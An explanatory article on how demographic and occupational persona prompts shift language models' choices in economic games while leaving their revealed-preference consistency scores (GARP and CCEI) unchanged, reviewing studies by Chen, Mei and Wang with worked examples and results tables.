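# How occupation and other persona prompts change language models' economic choices but not their consistency scores

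## Economic preferences, consistency tests and persona prompts

A persona prompt tells a large language model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an elderly decision maker, a mathematician or someone who cares only about fairness. Researchers combine these prompts with experiments that economists designed for people, in which a subject divides money with a stranger, pays into a common fund or chooses how much to gamble. Some researchers want to know how the models themselves behave, while others hope to use them as cheap stand-ins for human participants. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, called such a stand-in *Homo silicus*, after the *Homo economicus* of textbook theory. The economist gives it preferences and information, places it in a scenario and observes what it does.

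These experiments measure a model's preferences and whether its choices are consistent with one another, whatever preferences they show. Social preference is how much weight the model gives to other people's payoffs and to inequality, and risk preference is how it trades a higher average payoff against uncertainty. In experiments published in 2025, personas often changed a model's preferences without changing its consistency.

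### Budget tasks

Economists usually infer a person's preferences from her choices rather than from what she says, an approach known as revealed preference. If she chooses one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed that she likes the first at least as much as the second. One choice reveals little, but a series of choices at different prices can either establish a ranking or produce a contradiction.

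*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model a laboratory budget task. In each of 25 rounds, the model had 100 points to divide between two goods. Each point bought a stated amount of either good, and these amounts changed at random from round to round. The paper used four pairs of goods: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for oneself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes.

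*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) kept the risk and social versions. Its social prompt includes a worked example in which each point kept returns 0.8 dollars and each point given away returns 0.2, so a 90–10 split pays 72 dollars to the chooser and 2 to the other person. In the risk version, the chooser splits the points between Asset A and Asset B, only one of which pays out, each with a 50 per cent chance. A cautious chooser splits the points so that either asset would pay a similar amount, while one who cares only about the average payout puts all 100 points on the asset with the better rate.

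A researcher can estimate preferences from the same 25 choices by fitting a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. Chen and colleagues used (a·x₁ʳ + (1 − a)·x₂ʳ)^(1/r) for the social task, where x₁ is the chooser's own payoff and x₂ is the other person's. The weight a equals 1 for a purely selfish chooser. The exponent r, which cannot exceed 1, determines how the chooser responds to exchange rates. When r is near 1, the chooser gives the points to whoever gets the larger payoff per point, after weighting. When r is low, the chooser keeps the ratio between the two payoffs steadier, even if that means a much smaller total payoff. For the risk task they used a·u(x₁) + (1 − a)·u(x₂), where x₁ is the better of the two possible payoffs, x₂ is the worse, and u(x) is xʳ/r (or the logarithm of x when r is 0). Here 1 − r is a standard measure of risk aversion.

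All of this presupposes that some utility function describes the choices. That presupposition has its own test.

### GARP and a worked violation

Suppose a chooser divides 100 points between herself and another person in each of two social budgets. In Budget A, each point pays 1 dollar to either person, and she keeps 80 dollars and gives the other person 20, written (80, 20). In Budget B, each point pays 2 dollars to her or 0.5 dollars to the other person. She spends 20 points on herself and 80 on the other person, so each receives 40 dollars, written (40, 40).

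| Bundle in dollars (self, other) | Cost under budget A | Cost under budget B |
|---|---|---|
| (80, 20), chosen under A | 100 points | 80 points |
| (40, 40), chosen under B | 80 points | 100 points |

Relative to keeping a dollar, giving one away costs four times as much under B as under A, yet she gives more and keeps less under B. Under A she chose (80, 20) when she could have had (50, 50). Anyone who would rather see both people get more must rank (50, 50) above (40, 40), so she must also rank (80, 20) above (40, 40). But under B she chose (40, 40) when she could have had (100, 25), which gives both people more than (80, 20). That means she ranks (40, 40) above (80, 20), which contradicts the ranking from A.

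The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of several choices. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, set out the formal version. Let xₜ be the bundle chosen in round t and pₜ the list of prices in that round, so that pₜ·xₛ is what the bundle from round s would have cost in round t. Then:

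- xₜ is *directly revealed preferred* to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, and *strictly* so if pₜ·xₛ < pₜ·xₜ.
- xₜ is *revealed preferred* to xₛ if a chain of direct comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ.
- The choices satisfy GARP if, whenever xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, xₛ is not strictly directly revealed preferred to xₜ.

In the example, the prices in points per dollar are (1, 1) under A and (0.5, 2) under B. In each round, the chooser spent 100 points on one bundle when the other would have cost 80. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP.

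The axiom matters because of a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. A finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function for which every chosen bundle was the best one affordable. Researchers can therefore test whether any such function explains the choices without guessing its form or knowing what the chooser values.

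The test can detect inconsistent choices only when budgets cross. If one budget lies inside another, two choices that spend all the points cannot contradict each other, because the bundle chosen from the larger budget was not available under the smaller one. The experiment therefore uses 25 rounds at varying rates, which give a careless chooser many chances to be inconsistent.

### The CCEI

GARP either holds or fails, and a subject who misses by a few cents fails along with one who answers at random. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced in the early 1970s, grades the failure on a scale from 0 to 1. The idea is to shrink the budgets used in the comparisons until the contradictions disappear. Formally, pick a number e between 0 and 1 and count xₜ as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e·pₜ·xₜ, with a strict inequality for the strict relation. GARP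 under this weaker rule is called e-GARP, and

CCEI = the supremum (least upper bound) of the values of e for which the choices satisfy e-GARP.

In the worked example, when e is 0.81, each rejected bundle's cost of 80 points is still less than the reduced budget of 81, so the choices still contradict each other. When e is 0.80, each rejected bundle costs exactly the reduced budget, so neither comparison is strict and the choices pass. The CCEI is therefore 0.80.

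Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues against interpreting a CCEI of 0.8 as a chooser wasting 20 per cent of her money, as many empirical papers do. Waste makes sense only relative to a goal she could have reached with less money, and that goal cannot be ordinary utility, since no utility function fits her choices. The goal cannot be the bundles themselves either, because the saving from buying them more cheaply does not always match the CCEI. It does match in the worked example, where buying each bundle at the other round's prices would cost 160 points instead of 200, a saving of 20 per cent. But Echenique constructs another pair of choices, also with a CCEI of 0.8, where the same swap saves 35 per cent.

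Polisson and Quah give a careful interpretation of the CCEI, which Echenique recommends. A CCEI of 0.80 means that some well-behaved utility function comes close to explaining the choices, in the sense that in no round could the chooser have reached the same utility while saving materially more than 20 per cent of the budget. No well-behaved function does better, because under every one there is at least one round in which the chooser could have saved very nearly 20 per cent.

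"At least one round" matters because the index reflects how severe the worst contradiction is, not how often contradictions occur. Echenique gives the example of two shoppers over ten periods. Alice follows one set of tastes in nine periods and a different set in the other, while Bob alternates between the two sets throughout. Both score 0.8, although most people would call Alice the steadier of the two.

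A CCEI of 1 does not quite guarantee that GARP holds, because the index can miss a violation in which one rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews (2026) points this out in *Revealed Rationality* and proves that such ties have probability zero when prices are drawn at random from continuous distributions, the chooser spends the whole budget and each choice depends only on its own round's prices and income. I don't expect these missed violations to matter much in practice.

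A score of 0.80 is below the usual human average. Wang and colleagues collected mean scores from earlier experiments with people on comparable tasks and found a range of 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and 0.860 to 0.967 for social choices. Perfect consistency is less common than those averages might suggest. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) examined 154 people who each made 50 portfolio choices among three assets. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the mean CCEI was 0.870. Their task was harder to pass than a 25-round task with two goods, because an extra round can lower a CCEI but never raise it, so the figures are only loosely comparable.

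### What "rational" means here

Papers in this literature call the CCEI a rationality score, but "rationality" here means only consistency, not selfishness. A person who gives every point to the stranger in every round has a CCEI of 1. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) varied the price of giving to test whether a well-behaved preference ordering can express human subjects' concern for others. They argued that this is the proper question to ask about subjects who regularly forgo money in experiments, a behaviour some observers call irrational. They report that more than 98 per cent of their subjects chose consistently.

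Consistent choices can also be unwise. In the risk task, suppose a chooser puts all 100 points on Asset A in every round, even when Asset B pays four times as much at the same odds. This is a foolish way to invest, but it is perfectly consistent, because a utility function that depends almost entirely on the payoff from A explains every choice. Andrews, who proposes using GARP and similar axioms to evaluate and train AI systems, warns more generally that coherence is not sufficient for good behaviour, because the objective behind a coherent set of choices may be terrible.

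GARP applies to the choices of a single chooser, so the pooled purchases of a miser and a philanthropist need not satisfy it. Andrews therefore suggests using one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role, since it is unclear why answers given in different roles should agree.

### Four games

Budget tasks measure consistency well but take a lot of work, and much of the evidence about what models favour comes from simple games with a single decision. Four of these games come up repeatedly, and the amounts below are from Wang and colleagues.

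In the dictator game, a player decides how to divide 100 dollars with another person. A selfish player keeps everything. Because the recipient cannot refuse or retaliate, researchers take the amount given as a measure of altruism or concern for fairness. The wording has become fairly standard. For example, *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) gives its models nearly the same instructions.

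In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide the 100 dollars and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Wang and colleagues had models play each role separately and asked the responder for the smallest offer it would accept. A responder interested only in money should accept any positive amount, but people do not behave this way. According to *Probabilistic fair behaviors spark its boost in the Ultimatum Game* (2022), most human offers are between 40 and 50 per cent of the total, only about 3 per cent are below 20 per cent, and responders reject those low offers more than half the time. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) cites such rejections as evidence that people value equal outcomes for their own sake.

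Both players' choices in the ultimatum game are harder to interpret than the dictator's choice in the dictator game. A proposer may make a generous offer out of kindness or fear of rejection. A responder with a low acceptance threshold may care only about money, or may equally be happy for the proposer to do well. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) uses the responder's decision as a measure of altruism, which shows how much the label given to a choice depends on the researcher.

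The public goods game measures cooperation. Four players receive 20 dollars each and decide how much to contribute to a shared project. Each player keeps the rest and gets back half of the total contributions, so a contributed dollar returns 50 cents to the contributor and 2 dollars to the group as a whole. Each player ends with 40 dollars if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. But whatever the others do, a player who wants only money does best by contributing nothing. The prompt describes the project as water cleaning, which is in tension with a principle of experimental economics that Wang and colleagues list, that instructions should be neutral in context. A persona with views about the environment could respond to the water as well as to the payoffs.

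*The "bomb" risk elicitation task* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013) introduced the bomb risk game. One of 100 boxes contains a bomb, and the player decides how many boxes to open. She earns a dollar for each box opened, or nothing if the bomb is among them. Opening k boxes pays k dollars with probability (100 − k)/100, so the average payoff is k(100 − k)/100, which peaks at 25 dollars when k is 50. A player who is indifferent to risk therefore opens 50 boxes, while a risk-averse player opens fewer and a risk-seeking player opens more. The task requires little arithmetic, and loss aversion does not distort the results.

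### How a model receives a persona

A program that queries a language model usually sends a system message, which gives background and general guidance about how to behave, and a user message, which contains the question. Developers train models to treat the two differently. Experimenters normally put the persona in the system message and leave the rules of the game in the user message unchanged.

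The system message in the comparison condition also gives the model a role. Without a persona, the model acts as "a human decision maker" in Wang and colleagues' budget tasks and as "a helpful assistant" in their games. The rest of the message can also matter. In the social version of the budget task, the model is asked for the solutions it likes most. In the risk version, it is asked for solutions that maximize its payoff, so any persona is combined with an explicit instruction about what to pursue.

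The other setting that every study has to choose is temperature, which controls how much chance enters the answer. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns each candidate token i a raw score zᵢ and selects that token with probability

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all candidates. Suppose only two tokens are in play and their scores differ by 1. At a temperature of 1 the model picks the higher-scoring token about 73 per cent of the time, and at 0.5 about 88 per cent. At 0 it always takes the higher one, and at very high temperatures all tokens become equally likely. When a study reports 100 simulations of an elderly dictator, it has sent the same prompt to the same model 100 times, and the spread of the answers comes mainly from this sampling. It is a different thing from the spread among 100 elderly people.

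A descriptive persona gives a job, an age or a background but doesn't say what such a person would value. For example, one from the budget tasks reads, "I want you to act as an elderly decision maker." An occupational persona is a descriptive persona built on a job, often with a list of duties. In Wang and colleagues' prompts, the mathematician's duties include designing and deciphering encryption systems, which has no obvious connection to the task of splitting 100 dollars.

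A preference-stating persona specifies what a model should value or how much risk it should take. Horton and colleagues gave models one of three: "You only care about fairness between players", "You only care about the total payoff of both players" or "You only care about your own payoff". The models then chose between two fixed divisions of money, in games taken from an earlier study of human subjects. Without a persona, the models' choices differed. Llama-3-70B looked rather selfish, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the larger total. With a persona, the models nearly always picked the option that the stated value implied. One exception was a game in which DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B did not choose the more equal division, despite being told to care only about fairness.

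That result is useful, but it is mostly about following instructions, because the experimenter has written the preference into the prompt and can work out the right answer before the model replies. A descriptive persona doesn't determine a right answer in this way. If a model gives away more money as an elderly person than as a student, the link between age and generosity must come from something it learned in training, and whether real elderly people behave that way is a separate question.

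The two kinds are not always clearly distinct. In another experiment, Horton and colleagues told models "You are a socialist" or "You are a libertarian" and asked whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Most readers could guess how each persona would answer, even though neither label refers to prices.

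## Two early studies of GPT models with demographic and occupational personas

Later persona experiments used the consistency test and occupational prompts from two papers published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023 and 2024. Chen and colleagues mainly studied how consistently a GPT model chose in budget tasks, but also tried a few demographic personas. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT models play behavioural games, sometimes as a mathematician or a legislator.

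### Consistency scores and a simple rule

Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. They ran the 25-round task 100 times for each of the four pairs of goods, for a total of 10,000 decisions. They set the temperature to 0 and drew new exchange rates for each run, so the runs differed mainly because of those rates. In July 2023 they gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample, who saw either the standard version or one of two variants. In one variant the prices were reworded, and in the other people chose from a list of 11 options instead of dividing the points freely.

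| Mean CCEI | People, standard task | GPT, standard task | GPT, reworded prices | GPT, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

On the standard task, GPT chose more consistently than the human subjects in every domain, and 81 to 95 of its 100 runs in each domain satisfied GARP. Simulated choosers who picked points at random along each budget line had an average CCEI of about 0.72, and 99.9 per cent of them violated GARP, so the test was hard to pass by luck.

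The researchers then fitted the utility functions from the previous section. In the time task, the weight a applies to money today, and in the food task it applies to meat.

| Domain | a, people | a, GPT | r, people | r, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.618 | 0.508 | 0.335 | 0.488 |
| Time | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.981 | 0.466 |
| Social | 0.735 | 0.512 | 0.330 | 0.520 |
| Food | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.386 | 0.491 |

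People and GPT differ greatly in the social task. If each point pays 0.2 dollars to the chooser or 0.8 dollars to the stranger, the function fitted to the human data implies that the chooser keeps about 70 of the 100 points, while the one fitted to GPT implies about 20. Chen and colleagues describe GPT as more concerned for others, more patient and less fond of meat than people are.

Every number in the GPT columns is close to one half, and a less flattering reading is that GPT may simply have divided its points in proportion to the two exchange rates. When a and r both equal exactly one half, the chooser in effect maximizes √x₁ + √x₂. If a point buys m units of the first good or n units of the second, the best plan is then to spend 100·m/(m + n) points on the first, which is the same proportional split. At rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the split is 80–20, and GPT gave this answer when the researchers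 asked it a practice question with those rates in the social task.

Anyone who sticks to this rule has a CCEI of 1, since a well-behaved utility function explains every choice. But the rule ignores what the goods are. A model that makes trade-offs between itself and a stranger almost exactly as it does between meat and tomatoes may be applying one numerical rule rather than four sets of preferences. The fitted parameters can't distinguish these explanations, because the same choices produce the same estimates whether they come from a preference or a rule of thumb.

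GPT's runs also varied far less than the human subjects did. The standard deviation of the social weight a was 0.019 across runs and 0.203 across human subjects. The temperature of 0 explains only a little of this difference, because GPT's standard deviation was still only 0.025 at a temperature of 1.

### Eight demographic personas

Chen and colleagues added a persona by replacing the words "human decision maker" in the system message. The eight replacements described a woman, a man, a young child, an elderly person, someone with an elementary school education, someone with a college education, an Asian person and an African American person.

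None of the eight personas made a detectable difference to consistency. The researchers also compared preference parameters across personas. In all four domains, no parameter for any persona differed significantly from its baseline value, even at the lenient 10 per cent level. In the social task, for example, a ranged from 0.510 for the young child to 0.514 for the elderly person, compared with 0.512 for the plain "human decision maker", and the exponent r stayed between 0.517 and 0.525.

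Chen and colleagues find this reassuring, because it suggests that the model would not make worse decisions on behalf of some groups than others. But it is a problem for researchers who want to simulate human subjects, since a real young child would be unlikely to divide 100 points in proportion to two decimal exchange rates. Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that developers flatten the differences between demographic groups when they train models to avoid problematic statements about them. The model may also have treated each round as arithmetic, as its proportional rule suggests, in which case a few words about age or schooling may not have affected its choices.

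The contrast with real people is also weaker than the paper makes it sound. Chen and colleagues say that rationality and preferences varied across groups in their human sample, and this was true for some groups. Non-white subjects scored 0.031 lower on the CCEI, and subjects with no more than a high school education were more averse to risk. But neither the CCEI nor any preference parameter differed significantly by gender or age at the 5 per cent level, and those are probably the traits a persona study would try first. Every subject was an adult, so the sample has nobody to compare with the young child persona.

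### Reworded prices and lists of options

Small changes to the question lowered GPT's consistency scores, which the personas had not done. One variant reworded the returns, for example from 0.8 dollars per point to 1 dollar per 1.25 points. The budget was the same, but GPT's mean CCEI fell in every domain. In the social task it fell to 0.698, slightly below the average for random choice. In the other variant, GPT chose from 11 divisions spread along the same budget line, and its scores fell by a similar amount overall.

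Both changes lowered people's consistency scores much less than GPT's. Averaged over the four domains, the reworded prices lowered the human CCEI by 0.027 and GPT's by 0.154. The list of options lowered the human CCEI by 0.009 and GPT's by 0.147.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the model falls back on common phrases when a task looks unfamiliar. "50-50 split" might pull it towards the middle under the reworded prices, and "all or nothing" towards the first or last item on a list. This could be part of the explanation, but neither habit would lower the consistency score by itself, and nor would putting every point on Asset A. A model scores as badly as GPT did only if it switches between habits in a way that has little to do with the prices.

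The researchers did not estimate preferences for these two variants, because the choices no longer fitted any utility function well enough. They tested the personas only on the standard wording, where the model's choices were most consistent, so it is unknown whether a persona would have changed anything where they were less consistent.

### A Turing test without a conversation

Mei and colleagues tested March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The models played the dictator, ultimatum, trust, public goods and bomb risk games, and the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, an investor sends any part of 100 dollars to a banker, the amount triples, and the banker decides how much to send back. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 400 dollars if they cooperate and 300 if they defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 700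 and the cooperator gets nothing. In most games, each model played each role in 30 separate sessions, at a temperature of 1. The researchers compared the models with 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, who had played the same games on a teaching platform called MobLab.

In the familiar version of the Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* and found that judges picked each of three suitably prompted AI systems as the human at least half the time. Without a persona prompt, performance dropped sharply, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

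Mei and colleagues draw one of the model's moves and one human move at random from the same game, then check which is more common among people, so their test needs no conversation or judge. The model wins if its move is more common, loses if it is less common, and ties if the two are equally common.

In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-4 cooperated 91.7 per cent of the time and people 45.1 per cent, so defection is the more typical human move. GPT-4 loses when it cooperates and the person defects, which happens about 50 per cent of the time (0.917 × 0.549). It wins in the opposite case, about 4 per cent of the time, and the rest are ties.

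That was one of its worst games. Averaged over all eight roles, GPT-4 won 45.2 per cent of comparisons and lost 31.3 per cent, while GPT-3.5 won 30.0 per cent and lost 45.3 per cent. When two randomly drawn people were compared, each won 39.5 per cent of the time, so by this measure GPT-4 seemed more human than a randomly drawn person did.

The test rewards typical moves, so a model that always makes the most common human move can never lose, even though a group of such models would lack the variety of a human group. Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an interrogator who knew how the model plays would recognize it by its regularity. GPT-4 gave away exactly 50 dollars in every dictator game, while humans gave about 26 dollars on average, with a wide spread. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a model can stand in for a population.

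### Seven occupations

The default system message in these sessions was "You are a helpful assistant." For the occupational personas, Mei and colleagues replaced it with a job title and a list of core and supplemental tasks copied from O*NET, a database of occupations. Their mathematician therefore has duties involving encryption, as does the one in Wang and colleagues' later prompts. The seven jobs were mathematician, public relations specialist, journalist, investment fund manager, game theorist, teacher and legislator. The researchers chose them because an earlier OpenAI study had listed them as highly exposed to language models, not because anyone expected these workers to be especially generous or selfish.

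Personas had their clearest effect when GPT-4 played the responder in the ultimatum game. When asked for the lowest offer it would accept as a helpful assistant, GPT-4 mainly answered either 1 dollar or 50 dollars. As a mathematician, it mostly answered 1 dollar, a significant difference (p far below 0.001). The persona mainly made an existing answer much more frequent. Accepting 1 dollar is also the textbook solution for a player who cares only about money, so the word "mathematician" may have prompted the textbook answer rather than an imitation of how mathematicians feel about fairness.

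The main text presents this alongside the legislator, who demanded 50 dollars in most sessions. But according to the paper's supplement, neither that shift nor the similar shifts for the public relations specialist, the journalist and the fund manager were statistically significant. GPT-4 often chose 50 dollars even without a persona, so the legislator result looks less impressive than the main text suggests.

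In the dictator game, GPT-4 split the money evenly whatever its assigned occupation. Occupation affected GPT-3.5 more. It gave an average of 35 dollars as an assistant, more as a public relations specialist, journalist or fund manager, and less as a mathematician. As the proposer in the ultimatum game, it also offered less as a mathematician and more as a fund manager. In the trust game, it invested more as a mathematician, public relations specialist or journalist, while GPT-4's investments changed significantly only for the public relations specialist (p = 0.05).

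Mei and colleagues report the direction of most of these shifts but not their size. They describe occupational results only for the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, and none for the game theorist or the teacher. Seven jobs, two models and five roles make 70 possible comparisons, of which three or four should reach the 5 per cent level by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the mathematician's 1 dollar, but it could explain the public relations specialist's investment.

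Other changes to the prompt also shifted the models' choices. GPT-3.5's average gift in the dictator game rose from 35 dollars to 46 when the researchers asked it to explain its decision, and to 42 when they only mentioned that a game host was handing over the money. When they told GPT-4 the sex of the person making an ultimatum offer, it demanded more on average, whichever sex they named. In that last case, adding information evidently mattered more than what the information was. An occupational persona could shift choices for the same reason, and the experiment has no control, such as an equally long but irrelevant system message, to rule this out.

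### The gap between the two designs

Mei and colleagues looked for preferences behind the choices by assuming that a player maximizes b times its own payoff plus (1 − b) times its partner's. They found that b = 0.5 best predicted both models' behaviour and b = 0.6 best predicted people's. This method would return a best-fitting b even for a player whose choices were inconsistent with one another. The best fit was b = 1, complete selfishness, in the ultimatum game, but near 0.5 in the other games. The researchers did not estimate b separately for each occupation. They also could not compute a CCEI, which requires a series of budget choices at different prices, because each session had only one division of 100 dollars. A mathematician persona could therefore have made the model's choices less coherent without anyone noticing.

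Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a series of budgets but no occupations, and its choices didn't change with the persona's age or sex. In the study by Mei and colleagues, the same model's gifts varied with the occupation it was assigned. These results don't establish that jobs affect a model's choices and demographic labels don't, because the studies also differed in almost everything else. Chen and colleagues described each persona in a few words and asked for 25 divisions at awkward exchange rates, with the temperature set to 0. Mei and colleagues supplied a page of duties and asked for a single division of a round sum, with the temperature set to 1. They call their analysis of framing "far from systematic" and suggest trying demographic groups next. Separating these possible explanations required giving the same models both kinds of persona and both kinds of task, as Wang and colleagues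 did in 2025.

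## Fourteen personas tested on four models

Wang and colleagues gave the same 14 demographic and occupational personas to four models in budget tasks and games. In the budget tasks, no persona detectably changed how consistent a model's choices were. In the games, personas significantly changed the average choice in 100 of 280 comparisons.

Wang and colleagues varied personas and other prompt features to learn how much the results of experiments on language models depend on details that researchers often choose without much discussion. They reviewed 12 published experiments and found little agreement on these details. The experiments differed in temperature (0 in some, 1 in others) and in whether they promised imaginary payments, and only four reported how often the models failed to give a valid answer. Three assigned personas. In one of these, Brookins and DeBacker told GPT-3.5 to act as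 an undergraduate so that they could compare its choices with those of human undergraduates.

### Models and procedure

The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama and Qwen are small, with about 8 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), while DeepSeek has 671 billion. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size. None is a reasoning model, the kind that works through intermediate steps before answering. Developers have since released much stronger models.

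In the budget tasks, each simulation was a conversation of 25 rounds. In each round, the model was given one pair of exchange rates, along with all its earlier questions and answers, and responded with how many points to put in each account. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each combination of model, task and persona, and another 100 for each model and task without a persona, for a total of 300,000 budget decisions. They had calculated that 24 simulations in the risk task and 18 in the social task would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01 in the CCEI, if the scores varied as much as they had in Chen and colleagues' study.

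Each model ran at its default temperature, which was 1 for GPT-4o, 0.7 for Qwen, 0.6 for Llama and 0.3 for DeepSeek. Comparisons between models therefore mix differences in the models with differences in sampling randomness. Comparisons between a persona and the baseline within a model avoid this problem because both used the same temperature.

The models also played four single-decision games: dictator, ultimatum, public goods and bomb risk. Each model took both roles in the ultimatum game, which made five decisions. The researchers collected 100 valid answers for each decision in each condition, or 30,000 in total. The public goods prompt described a three-round game, but the researchers used only the first round.

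Every game prompt included a worked example. In the bomb risk game, the example was a player who opens 60 boxes, hits the bomb and earns nothing. An example that ends in a loss might make a model more cautious, so the average number of boxes it opens may not accurately measure its risk preference. But all the personas saw the same example, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them.

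### The persona prompts

All 14 personas were descriptive. Eight were the demographic personas used by Chen and colleagues, which covered sex, age, education and ethnicity. The other six were occupations, namely mathematician, public relations specialist, journalist, investment fund manager, economist and legislator. Mei and colleagues had used all of these occupations except economist, as well as game theorist and teacher, which this study did not include.

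A demographic persona changed only a few words of the system message. In the games, the researchers inserted the persona into the baseline sentence, "You are a helpful assistant", which produced some odd prompts, such as "You are a helpful young child assistant". It is unclear from this prompt whether the model should split 100 dollars as a child would or as an assistant would.

The occupational personas changed much more of the prompt. Like Mei and colleagues, Wang and colleagues gave a job title followed by lists of core and supplemental tasks. The mathematician's core tasks, for example, include writing research reports and keeping up with the field. In the games, the occupational prompts also dropped the words "helpful" and "assistant". The mathematician prompt therefore differed from the baseline in its job, its length and its lack of an instruction to be helpful.

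### Consistency scores

The table gives each model's mean CCEI without a persona. It also gives the scores from two other variations. In one, the model received all 25 rounds in one prompt, and in the other, it chose from a list of 21 divisions in steps of 5 points.

| Task and model | Baseline | All 25 rounds in one prompt | List of 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
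| Risk, DeepSeek | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Risk, Llama | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Risk, Qwen | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Social, GPT-4o | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Social, DeepSeek | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Social, Llama | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Social, Qwen | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

In the baseline, GPT-4o and DeepSeek chose more consistently than Chen and colleagues' human subjects in both tasks. Qwen did so only in the social task, and Llama scored below the human subjects in the risk task. All four models scored well above simulated random choosers.

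Four models, two tasks and 14 personas gave 112 comparisons between a persona and the baseline. None was significant after correction for the number of tests (all p-values were above 0.1). The occupational prompts had no more effect than the demographic ones, although they added several lines about duties unrelated to dividing points.

The small models' scores did fall when they received all of a task's rounds in one prompt. Llama's CCEI fell from 0.968 to 0.756 in the social task, and Qwen's fell from 0.980 to 0.739 in the risk task. Both lower scores are close to the 0.72 that random choosers averaged in Chen and colleagues' simulations. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt may not support step-by-step reasoning. A simpler possibility is that a model answering one round at a time has a short record of its earlier choices and can repeat them.

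Multiplying all the returns by 10, 100 or 1,000 also made Qwen less consistent, even though it left the exchange rate between the two accounts unchanged. Qwen's CCEI fell from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and then 0.802 in the risk task, and from 0.994 to 0.991, 0.968 and then 0.935 in the social task. Human subjects might reasonably become more careful with larger sums, but that would not make their choices contradict each other.

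Other changes had little or no effect. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 made no significant difference for any model. Without the promise of payment, GPT-4o's score in the risk task fell by 0.004. Removing the worked example didn't change the risk scores significantly, but in the social task GPT-4o's score rose slightly and DeepSeek's and Qwen's fell.

The personas did not change the consistency scores, and at least for Llama and Qwen, this isn't just because nothing could lower them. The personas may still have changed the budget choices, since a model can move from one consistent pattern to another. Wang and colleagues did not report preference estimates from the budget tasks, so their evidence on preferences comes from the games.

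### How the models played without a persona

The models differed considerably in the games. GPT-4o gave 50 dollars in all 100 dictator games, and as a responder in the ultimatum game it accepted as little as 1 dollar every time. DeepSeek always contributed half of its 20 dollars in the public goods game and always opened 50 of the 100 boxes in the bomb risk game.

Fifty boxes is the right answer for a player who is indifferent to risk, but it is also the midpoint of the scale, which DeepSeek chose in the public goods game too. We can't tell from these answers alone whether DeepSeek calculated the best average payoff or just tends to pick the midpoint.

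Wang and colleagues compared these baseline choices with the human data that Mei and colleagues had used. No model was consistently more generous or more selfish than people. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen gave more than people did in the dictator game. As responders, all the models except DeepSeek would accept less than people would. DeepSeek contributed more than people to the public good, and Qwen contributed less. In the bomb risk game, GPT-4o and Llama were more cautious than people, while DeepSeek and Qwen were less cautious.

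A persona's effect also depends on how the model answers without one. In Mei and colleagues' study, the clearest occupational effect was that the mathematician persona moved GPT-4 towards accepting 1 dollar. As a responder, GPT-4o already answered 1 dollar every time without a persona, so a mathematician persona could not move it the same way, whatever the model associates with mathematicians.

### The sensitivity score

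To summarize the effects of a prompt change, Wang and colleagues define a sensitivity score. For each model i, task m and condition s, they compare the average outcome with the baseline in a two-sample t-test, which gives a p-value pᵢₘₛ. The score is the share of these tests that are significant at the 5 per cent level:

λ(S) = Σ 1{pᵢₘₛ < 0.05} / (|I| · |M| · |S|)

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. |I| is the number of models, |M| the number of tasks and |S| the number of conditions, such as the 14 personas. A score of 0 means no comparison was significant, and 1 means all were. The researchers also calculate the score for a single task using only that task's tests.

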